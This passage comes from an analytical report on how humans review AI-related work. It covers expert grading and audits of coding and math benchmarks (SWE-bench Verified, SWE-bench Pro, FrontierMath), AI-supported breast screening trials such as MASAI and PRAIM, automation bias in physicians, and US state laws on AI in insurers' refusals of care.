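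Different people reviewed different aspects of each task. A generalist confirmed that the task followed the project's rules. Someone from the occupation then judged whether it was realistic and whether a colleague could do it with the material supplied. A further expert worked with its author until the task was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews and five on average.

On 220 of the tasks, experts scored the models by comparing unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes on average, but agreement between experts was only 70.8%. This figure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so it is not comparable with the physics students' 71%, which counts only exact matches among three labels. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins and never called a tie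 would score 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable because their scores are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss.

When other experts re-rated comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings judged the model's work better. Accountants or nurses are more likely to differ over what makes a report good than to be careless, given that they spend nearly two hours on a comparison. If so, requiring 90% agreement would exclude them without making the scores more accurate. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable habits, such as Grok sometimes referring to itself by name.

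### How developers screened SWE-bench Verified

Benchmark tests may need checking even in software, where a program either passes them or fails. SWE-bench measures whether AI can repair real faults in open-source programs. Each task gives the model a fault report, called an issue, and the code as it stood before a human programmer repaired it. The model writes its own repair without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if every test passes. The tests come from the programmer's repair, so they may require details that nobody could guess from the issue.

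In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench tasks whose issue was too vague or whose tests would reject valid repairs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company's engineers first labelled 50 tasks to use as an entrance test for reviewers. Then 93 developers with experience in Python, the language used in the tasks, screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for each fault, and a rating of 2 or 3 from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified.

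Under OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, reviewers saw the issue, the original repair and the tests, but were not to read the discussion below the issue, because a model would not see it. They had to explain each of these ratings in at least 100 characters. The instructions also warned them to look for tests that relied on a function name or error message that appeared in the original repair but not in the issue.

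This process was more thorough than most datasets get, and outsiders trusted it. Three people had checked each task in the final set, which is partly why Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

### What the 2026 audit found

The estimate was too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team verified any problem they flagged. The reviewers found flaws in the tests or description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way, and in 18.8% they checked for things that the description did not mention. The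 remaining flawed tasks had other faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed tasks are overrepresented among them, since a bad test can make a task harder to pass, so we can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the 500 even if the other 362 were all sound, so 16% is a minimum. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because models tend to pass those.

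The lack of a route for disputes does not explain why the reviewers of 2024 missed these flaws, because a single objection was enough to remove a task. Every flawed task that survived did so because all three reviewers missed the flaw or considered it minor. The reviewers also had the relevant documents. In one task that the audit faults, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. The reviewers had both the tests and the issue, and the guidelines had warned about exactly this problem.

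The reviewers' qualifications may explain part of it. They knew Python but not necessarily the programs in question, although they had time to get to know them. They also had no record of a strong model repeatedly failing the same task, which the auditors used in 2026 to decide where to look. A reviewer who reads a test alongside the repair it was written for can easily see its requirements as natural.

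The share of flawed tasks at the start also mattered. Suppose 600 of 1,000 candidate tasks are flawed and a panel catches 90% of them. The accepted set then contains 60 flawed tasks and at most 400 sound ones, so at least 13% of it is flawed. A panel reviewing a mostly flawed dataset therefore needs a higher catch rate than one reviewing a mostly clean dataset to reach the same quality.

The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the task descriptions from memory, so its training data probably included them. No reviewer could have found this problem by reading the tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

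### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Software had screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final judgement. This review identified 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were identified as broken.

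The engineers had to form their own opinion from the task, the tests and the original repair before they looked at the software's analysis, which is a sensible precaution against automation bias. They sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. They were also more likely than the agents to call a task broken, so they were not just copying the agents. But they saw only flagged tasks, so their count of broken tasks may be too low.

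OpenAI traces the faults to the source of the tasks. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and did not intend them as a fair examination for strangers. This had also been true of SWE-bench Verified. In February OpenAI had defended SWE-bench Pro mainly on the grounds that models seemed to have memorised less of it, which is evidence about a different problem. A tougher evidence standard, under which nobody recommends a benchmark before engineers have checked a sample of its tests, would probably have prevented the mistake. (The section on analytics covers how much a sample can prove.)

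Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems to test AI, and a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42%. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

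Errors were slightly more common in the easier problems than in the hardest ones. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 easier problems (43%) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the research-level set (38%).

The effort required to check answers is a better explanation here than poor qualifications, which are unlikely to be the cause. A mathematician cannot properly check an answer without solving much of the problem, and a reviewer who only reads the author's solution may make the same mistake. The lack of a way to dispute answers probably mattered more than it did for the coding tasks. Epoch keeps all but twelve of the problems private so that models cannot learn the answers, so outside mathematicians cannot report errors in the private ones.

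### Pay and pace

A client's schedule and budget usually set the deadline for a preference comparison, and how labellers are paid largely determines how long they look at each item. In the Mechanical Turk study, workers earned one cent per comparison. To earn $6 an hour, a worker would have to complete 600 comparisons in that hour, or one every six seconds, including the time to read both answers.

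Experts can earn much more and still have a reason to hurry. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) paid mathematics PhD students $26 for each problem they reviewed, which is $156 an hour if a review takes ten minutes and $26 an hour if it takes an hour. The students also chose problems they felt familiar with from a pool of about 1,000. This was a reasonable way to match reviewers to subjects, but it let them choose the easiest problems, and the problems they reviewed are not a random sample. At least 92.8% of those problems got the top score on each of the five qualities rated, which may overstate the quality of the whole dataset.

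Some platforms also set time limits. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert on a contract for a leading AI lab recalls that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that tasks which ran over went unpaid. The project's workforce tripled at the same time, so she had to compete for work. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes a labeller in Nairobi employed by Sama, which supplied workers to Meta. Meta's tracking system recorded everything from her bathroom breaks to her daily productivity. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems of data workers in the United States.

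These accounts are evidence that labellers work under pressure, but they do not measure how many more errors labellers make because of it. A labeller on a piece rate earns nothing extra for checking a doubtful fact, and under a strict time limit she may lose the fee for the whole task. If the supplier also scores her on agreement with others, her safest course is to guess what the majority will choose. A client could measure the effect of time pressure by planting the same errors in two batches and giving labellers twice as long for one of them.

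Pay can also encourage people to write bad questions. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer circe, describes a friend who writes mathematics problems for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. He earns nothing for a problem if the model solves it quickly. The model will also fail if the question is ambiguous or the supplied answer is wrong, so a flawed problem can earn him the same fee as a hard one unless the mathematicians who have to approve it notice. According to circe, these reviewers get $25 an hour, half the rate the platform advertises.

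## Medical diagnosis: AI-assisted breast screening

A developer who finds a wrong label can correct it and retrain the model. If a radiologist misses a tumour on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), the woman may not have another scan for two years, and the tumour can grow in the meantime. Screening programmes therefore had strict rules on human review long before they had AI, and trials of AI in screening also test new review rules.

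### Two readers and a consensus conference

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, second readers examine about 2,300 women's mammograms for each extra cancer they find.

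In Germany the two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. They recall the woman for further tests only if the suspicion persists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for 461,818 German women, some of whose radiologists used AI. For every 1,000 women, about 118 scans went to a consensus conference, radiologists recalled 42 women, and six had breast cancer.

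In German breast screening, one reader's suspicion is enough to send a case to a consensus conference, because missing a cancer is worse than holding an unnecessary discussion. The conference then removes most of the false alarms. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification differs in that a single refusal blocks the action.

A second reader adds more if her mistakes differ from the first reader's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German screening unit where the average radiologist flagged 76.5% of the cancers that the study found, and pairs flagged 91.3%. Pairs whose mistakes were fully independent would have flagged about 94.5%. Germany and Sweden both call their procedure double reading, but in the Swedish region of Skåne the second reader can see the first one's assessment, which makes it easier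 to copy a mistake.

### One mammogram through the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Skåne used a program called Transpara to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) shows one of these scans, from a woman who turned out to have a tumour 5 mm across.

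A radiographer took two views of each breast, and the hospital's image system randomly assigned the scan to the AI group. Transpara then gave it a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale designed to put about a tenth of scans at each score. This scan scored 10, so two radiologists had to read it, instead of the one required for a score of 9.

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the images without the program's marks. When they switched the marks on, a circle appeared around a small mass with spiky edges. A reader in the trial could clear a scan, recall the woman, ask for better images or refer the case to a consensus meeting. The radiologists recalled this woman, and tests confirmed an invasive cancer that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

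The trial's review settings depended on the score:

| Setting | Score 1–9 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer qualification | One breast radiologist with more than two years' experience | Two different breast radiologists |
| Evidence standard | Read all the images; for scores of 8 and 9, read them again with the AI's marks | Read the images without marks, then with them; recall the riskiest 1% of women unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |
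| Escalation route | Consensus meeting of two radiologists, who decide jointly | The same |
| Turnaround | No stated deadline | No stated deadline, but a flag on the riskiest 1% lets radiologists read them first |

If the program produced no score, as happened with 0.7% of scans, the scan went back to ordinary double reading.

The MASAI team wanted the AI to have some influence on radiologists, whereas most oversight rules try to limit a machine's influence on the reviewer. They expected radiologists to look harder at scans they knew were high-risk and to recall fewer healthy women when they knew a scan was low-risk. They hid the AI's marks at first so that radiologists would examine the whole image, but left its risk score visible.

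The missing deadline is less worrying than it would be for a head scan with a possible bleed, since most women who attend screening have no symptoms and a few days probably make little difference. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time spent on each scan, but assumed that a radiologist reads about 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

### What MASAI found

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström and colleagues report the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers the period after screening. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how much chance could have affected each rate.

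| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than those without it (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44.2% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The reduction in hours may differ from the reduction in readings, because a radiologist reading alone might take longer over each scan.

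An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnoses before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. It was the trial's main outcome, because finding more tumours is of little use if screening still misses the dangerous ones. The team had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if it caused at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure narrowly passed. The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An article on ecancer, an oncology news site, nevertheless reported that AI-supported screening "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

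The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. On these figures, most of the extra tumours would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when they were larger and harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, which would make them cases of overdiagnosis. Reassuringly, each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be overdiagnosed. But the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

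There are other reasons to be cautious about copying the procedure elsewhere. All the readings took place at one centre, with one brand of X-ray machine and one AI program. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and Lång and colleagues expect the qualification for reading alone would need revision where readers are less experienced.

The software also changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score was about 45% with both versions. In MASAI, a second radiologist reads the scans that score 10, so a software update can change which women get a second reading even if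 the hospital keeps the same review rules.

Some authorities already consider the evidence good enough. Italy's national guideline suggests using AI to decide whether one or two people read the screening images of women at average risk, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026).

### Other places to put the AI

The German study PRAIM, by Eisemann and colleagues, kept both radiologists for every scan. The AI program, made by Vara, tagged scans it classified as clearly normal. It also provided a "safety net", an alert that prompted a radiologist to look again if she had passed a scan the program rated highly suspicious.

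ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, treated the AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent the scan to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that one radiologist plus AI performed about as well as two radiologists. Lehnen and colleagues also used AI as a third reader.

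| Study | Design | Human readers | Role of the AI | Cancers found, compared with double reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two randomly assigned groups | One or two | Chooses the number of readers and marks suspicious areas | 29% more |
| PRAIM | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Two | Tags normal scans and warns about suspicious ones | 17.6% more, after adjustment |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Different combinations of readers for the same women | One, in the comparison reported here | Replaces the second reader | About 4–5% more |
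| Lehnen and colleagues | Different combinations of readers for the same women | Two | Adds a third reading | 9.5% more |

The studies tested different procedures, so an average of the last column would not describe any procedure that a hospital could follow. MASAI removed a radiologist from most readings, while PRAIM removed none.

The AI's place in the screening process also determines how much work it creates. In Sweden, the algorithm used in MASAI saved radiologists time. In Germany, Lehnen and colleagues used a version of Transpara that, according to its manufacturer, has the same algorithm. As a third reader, it found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, but it took up more of radiologists' time by raising the number of cases at the consensus conference from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838.

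Another difficulty with PRAIM is that its radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and they used it more for easy scans. The program tagged 59.4% of the AI group as normal but only 53.3% of the control group. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0 in the control group, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the pair of readers and the program's prediction, the figures were 6.7 cancers against 5.7 and 37.4 recalls against 38.3. The adjustment more than doubled the AI group's advantage in detection and turned its higher recall rate into a slightly lower one.

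Adjusting for easier scans is reasonable, but the result then depends on adjusting for the right things. The team checked for leftover bias by testing whether a "placebo" intervention appeared to have an effect. The estimated effect was only 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a sizeable bias. Some co-authors are affiliated with Vara.

The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) has a stated policy of not pooling implementation studies with different comparators, but it combines MASAI with two trials that compared readings of the same women. The combined estimate is 13% more cancers, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. This is much less certain than the estimate from MASAI alone because the calculation counts differences between trial results as uncertainty, and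 trials of different procedures can be expected to produce different results.

### Physicians with a failing AI

All these studies used software that worked. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when it stops working. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recordings of heartbeats as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. They told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they set its advice to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last.

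Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the advice before they classified a recording. The other half had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Forming a view first is a common remedy for automation bias, and it seems ideal for a shared template because any reviewer in any job could do it.

Judging before seeing the advice did not help. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, the physicians who judged first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the advice at the start. The initial answers of those who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but they abandoned correct answers in favour of wrong advice.

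Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy made physicians doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. Their confidence in their initial answers fell during the experiment, although the answers did not get worse. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

The experiment was small, and 18 of the people counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Few real systems fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. In the last ten recordings, the team also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong. This may have confused people for reasons unrelated to the advice.

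The screening evidence also does not refute the remedy of having reviewers judge first. PRAIM's safety-net alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan normal, and the alerts radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all those in the AI group. So judging first may work well when the second opinion is usually right. But none of the screening studies compared judging before seeing the AI's output with judging after, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that neither order can be relied on to expose a broken system.

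An individual radiologist would struggle to notice such a failure. If she reads 5,000 scans a year, she will see perhaps 30 cancers, too few to tell whether the software has become slightly worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor results across many cases. Similarly, the MASAI team tracked the overall recall rate for any drop below its level before the trial. They also checked cancer detection after 80,000 women and could stop the trial if the detection rate in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000.

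Automation bias also appears in experiments with working but imperfect software. In the knee-scan study that Bauer cites, it accounted for nearly half of the clinicians' errors, but the AI could still have been a large benefit overall. If AI help cut a hospital's errors from 100 to 40, and 18 of the remaining 40 came from following bad advice, patients would still be much better off. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy, which suggests that rules may not work well if they rely on making reviewers aware of the bias.

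### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the job if they always have help. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterward. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline.

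Doctors do better when they use the AI. Sánchez also reports a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of unaided skill therefore does the most harm when the AI is unavailable or wrong, which is also when a hospital most needs its human reviewers.

MASAI could hardly have detected this kind of loss, because its radiologists kept practising without AI throughout the trial. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the control group. If a hospital adopted the MASAI procedure for every woman, its radiologists would no longer get that practice unless it set aside some sessions for unaided reading. Checking training labels would not require such a rule, where a labeller can often look at an item again without a patient waiting.

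### Knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene

A 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* argues that clinicians' review of AI is often symbolic. Critics make much the same complaint about doctors who sign off insurance refusals. Under proposals to make the review of AI meaningful, clinicians would need knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. The evidence from breast screening allows a rough test of each condition.

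MASAI's radiologists knew how to read scans, and the trial reserved single reading for those with more than two years' experience. The heart-sound physicians had less expertise on average, but the more experienced among them were no better at resisting bad advice. Neither group knew how reliable the system was at that moment, and no medical training provides that knowledge.

In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans it had left untagged. Easy scans take less time anyway, and Eisemann and colleagues could not time the control group, so nobody knows how much of the difference the tag caused. Extra time also doesn't guarantee better review, as with the heart-sound physicians, who could replay each recording as often as they liked.

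The radiologists had the authority to overrule the AI and often did. In MASAI, they were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. In PRAIM, they rejected just over half of the safety-net alerts they saw. Their review affected decisions, but frequent disagreement does not prove good judgement, and some of the rejected alerts may have concerned real cancers.

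The ability to intervene was the easiest condition to meet. A MASAI radiologist could recall a woman whatever her AI score, or refer her case to a consensus meeting. The physicians in the heart-sound laboratory study also had the time, authority and means to override the AI whenever they wanted, and most had at least some relevant knowledge. They still did worse with a failing AI than on their own.

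The four conditions are therefore sensible minimum requirements, but a hospital can meet them all and still have ineffective review. They don't require evidence that the system is currently working, or any measurement of whether reviewers catch its mistakes. A screening programme could measure this with seeded errors, by adding old scans with proven cancers to the worklist, giving some of them falsely low scores, and counting how many the lone reader catches.

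### The case for less oversight

The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues instead for medical AI that needs less clinician oversight. If review is often weak, a hospital might do better to use systems that are safe without it than to keep adding conditions for the reviewer.

Human involvement can make a good system worse. On the first ten heart recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time, and the physicians who used it were right 81% of the time. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases. Those without it scored 74%, hardly any worse, while the model alone scored 92%. Some systems already work without a specialist. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, an autonomous program for detecting eye disease correctly identified 87.2% of those who had it and 90.7% of those who did not. These results met the targets agreed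 in advance for the US regulator.

In breast screening, Price's argument is strongest for the scans the AI scores as low-risk. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists read 30,464 scans with scores from 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At 50 scans an hour, that is about 100 radiologist hours for each cancer. Those hours might prevent more harm if radiologists spent them on high-risk scans or on patients with symptoms.

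Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, which were more than half of the total. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. When radiologists read every scan, detection was 17.6% higher. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women from the 154,891 scans tagged as normal and found only 20 cancers. The calculation cannot include cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed.

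The few cancers that software misses can be aggressive. Lehnen and colleagues found 13 cancers to which Transpara gave less than the top score. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and three of those four had scores of 7 or lower. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist would still have read those mammograms, but no radiologist would read them if the programme automatically cleared low scores.

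Unread scans also make it harder to notice when the program deteriorates. Auditing a small sample of them would help little, because cancers are so rare among low-scoring scans. At MASAI's rate of six in 30,464, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no cancer about 82% of the time. If the rate doubled, the sample would still contain none about two-thirds of the time. A sample of that size would be almost certain to include a cancer only after a gross failure, such as the scores becoming meaningless, so that low-scoring scans contained cancers at the general rate of about six per 1,000. Even then, a radiologist would have to spot the cancer.

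## Health insurance: reviewing AI-assisted refusals of care

While a radiologist who reviews a scan decides what should happen to the patient next, a health insurer's doctor decides whether the insurer will pay for it, usually without meeting the patient. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, were refusing claims in bulk. A program called PxDx compared the codes for each test or treatment and the patient's diagnosis, and picked out pairs that Cigna did not accept. A company doctor then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, according to the report, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

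That is about 100 hours of work. At ten minutes a claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for both months.

Cigna called ProPublica's report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software and not AI, that it dealt with common, low-cost procedures, and that the refusals did not deny anyone care because the patients had already been treated. A refused claim can still leave a patient with a bill. Whether a second of review is enough depends on the reason for the refusal. Software can establish that two codes don't match, and a doctor adds little by checking them again. But if the insurer refuses a claim on the grounds that the patient did not need the test, someone has to know something about that patient. Cigna's reviewers had the right qualification but, according to ProPublica, they had almost no evidence to review.

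### One request, from screening to independent review

Cigna's doctors were reviewing claims for past treatment, but most of the newer rules concern prior authorisation, in which an insurer pays for a treatment only if it has approved it in advance. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes prior authorisation as one of the few tools insurers have for controlling spending, and also as a cause of delays and refusals of care that patients need.

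The usual question is whether the treatment is medically necessary, meaning roughly that it suits the patient's condition by accepted clinical standards. The answer depends on the patient's own history, unlike a policy that excludes cosmetic surgery for everyone, which a clerk can apply.

Suppose a woman in Texas has severe back pain, and her doctor wants to give her a steroid injection near the spine. His office sends her private insurer the diagnosis, the procedure code and his notes. The insurer's software checks them against its criteria, such as whether she has already tried physiotherapy. If everything matches, the software can approve the request in minutes without anyone reading it.

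Suppose instead that the software finds no record of physiotherapy. *SB 815* (2025), a Texas Association of Health Plans briefing against tighter rules, describes what Texas law already required in such a case. Only a doctor licensed in Texas may decide that the injection is not medically necessary. Before refusing, the insurer must offer her doctor a peer-to-peer review, which is a discussion of the case with a physician in the same or a similar specialty. That discussion might settle the matter if the physiotherapy was recorded in a scanned letter that the software could not read.

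If the insurer still refuses, it must send a notice with its main reasons, the clinical basis, the screening criteria and the appeal procedure. A physician must decide the final appeal, and the patient's doctor can ask for a physician in the same or a similar specialty. After that, the patient can go to an independent review organisation. Arizona has a similar last stage. Under the Arizona Legislature's *20-2537. External independent review; expedited external independent review*, the insurer's agent forwards the medical records it used, and the patient has five business days to add evidence.

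After an insurer refuses care, the patient or her doctor has to request each further stage of review, and a patient in pain may give up or pay for the injection herself. In German breast screening, by contrast, a scan goes to a consensus conference automatically if even one radiologist finds it suspicious.

### Five state laws

RISE, a company that runs conferences for health insurers, reports in *AI health insurance laws* (2026) that seven states passed laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Six other states, including California, Arizona and Texas, already had such laws. The table compares Iowa and Washington with those three.

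| State law | Who may refuse on medical necessity | Evidence or explanation required | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues | The reviewer considers the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and her individual circumstances | It may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
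| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Individual review and independent medical judgement, with no list of records | Not mentioned, but the director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Texas SB 815 | A doctor licensed in Texas, under earlier law | The notice of refusal gives the clinical basis and the criteria | It may not make a refusal "wholly or partly", but may do administrative work and detect fraud |
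| Iowa HF 2635 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer, depending on who made the request | A written explanation gives the reasons and criteria | It may do the first review, but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or health professional acting within their scope of practice | The same three things as in California | It may process and approve requests, but may not be the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care |

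The most important difference is how far AI may contribute to a refusal. Suppose the software recommends that the insurer refuse the injection, and a doctor reads the file and agrees. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes the Iowa and Washington statutes as bans on relying solely on AI, so this refusal would be lawful in both states if the doctor met the other conditions. The Arizona Legislature's *20-3407. Denial of prior authorization; review of prior authorization* would also permit it if the medical director exercised independent judgement.

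The answer in Texas is less clear. The Texas Legislature prohibited using an automated decision system to make a refusal, even in part, and defined such systems to include those that only suggest or recommend a decision. A recommendation that sways a doctor arguably makes part of the decision. But an earlier draft, *S.B. No. 815*, would also have prohibited using a system to suggest a refusal or assist in making one, and the final text lacks those words. This suggests that legislators meant to allow recommendations.

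The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) probably allows software to approve requests for care. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a licensed professional, which seems to rule out automatic approval. But that sentence refers back to a rule that restricts only who may deny or modify a request, and another clause lets ordinary staff approve one.

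Cigna's reply that PxDx was not AI would not have helped it much under these rules. California's rule covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". Arizona's final law dropped the earlier versions' focus on AI, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), and regulates the doctor instead. Arizona Legislature records show that the same requirement of individual review applies to claims for past treatment. An Arizona insurer would break that rule if it refused claims on medical necessity by signing them in unread batches, whatever software had selected them.

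The reviewer's specialty also matters more in some states than in others. California requires competence in the clinical issues but names no specialty. In Iowa, consultations and appeals must involve reviewers who meet state requirements for specialty and experience. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* describes a medical director with an active, unrestricted Arizona licence, so a heart specialist could decide about a back injection. One exception, in FindLaw's *Health care insurers requirements; medical directors*, is that a chiropractor must review the refusal of a chiropractor's request.

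Some states also make it easier to find out who refused care. California insurers must give the treating provider the reviewer's name and direct telephone number. A doctor who had to take calls about every refusal would find it hard to get through thousands of cases a day. Washington insurers must disclose the reviewer's credentials and specialty to both patient and provider. Arizona, by contrast, stopped requiring medical directors to sign refusals in September 2025, though insurers must keep an internal record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*.

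### Deadlines

California gives insurers five business days to decide an ordinary request and at most 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. Both periods start once the insurer receives the information it has asked for and reasonably needs, so an incomplete file can postpone the deadline.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, set its own time limits in a 2024 rule. Starting in 2026, certain plans must decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days. The limits apply to Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's own insurance for older and disabled people. They also apply to Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, which cover children and people on low incomes, whether a state or a private company runs the plan. They do not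 apply to prescription drugs, employers' plans, private plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, or traditional Medicare.

A deadline limits how long a decision can take, but it doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing the request. An insurer could leave a request untouched for six days, give a doctor one second to refuse it, and still meet the federal deadline.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

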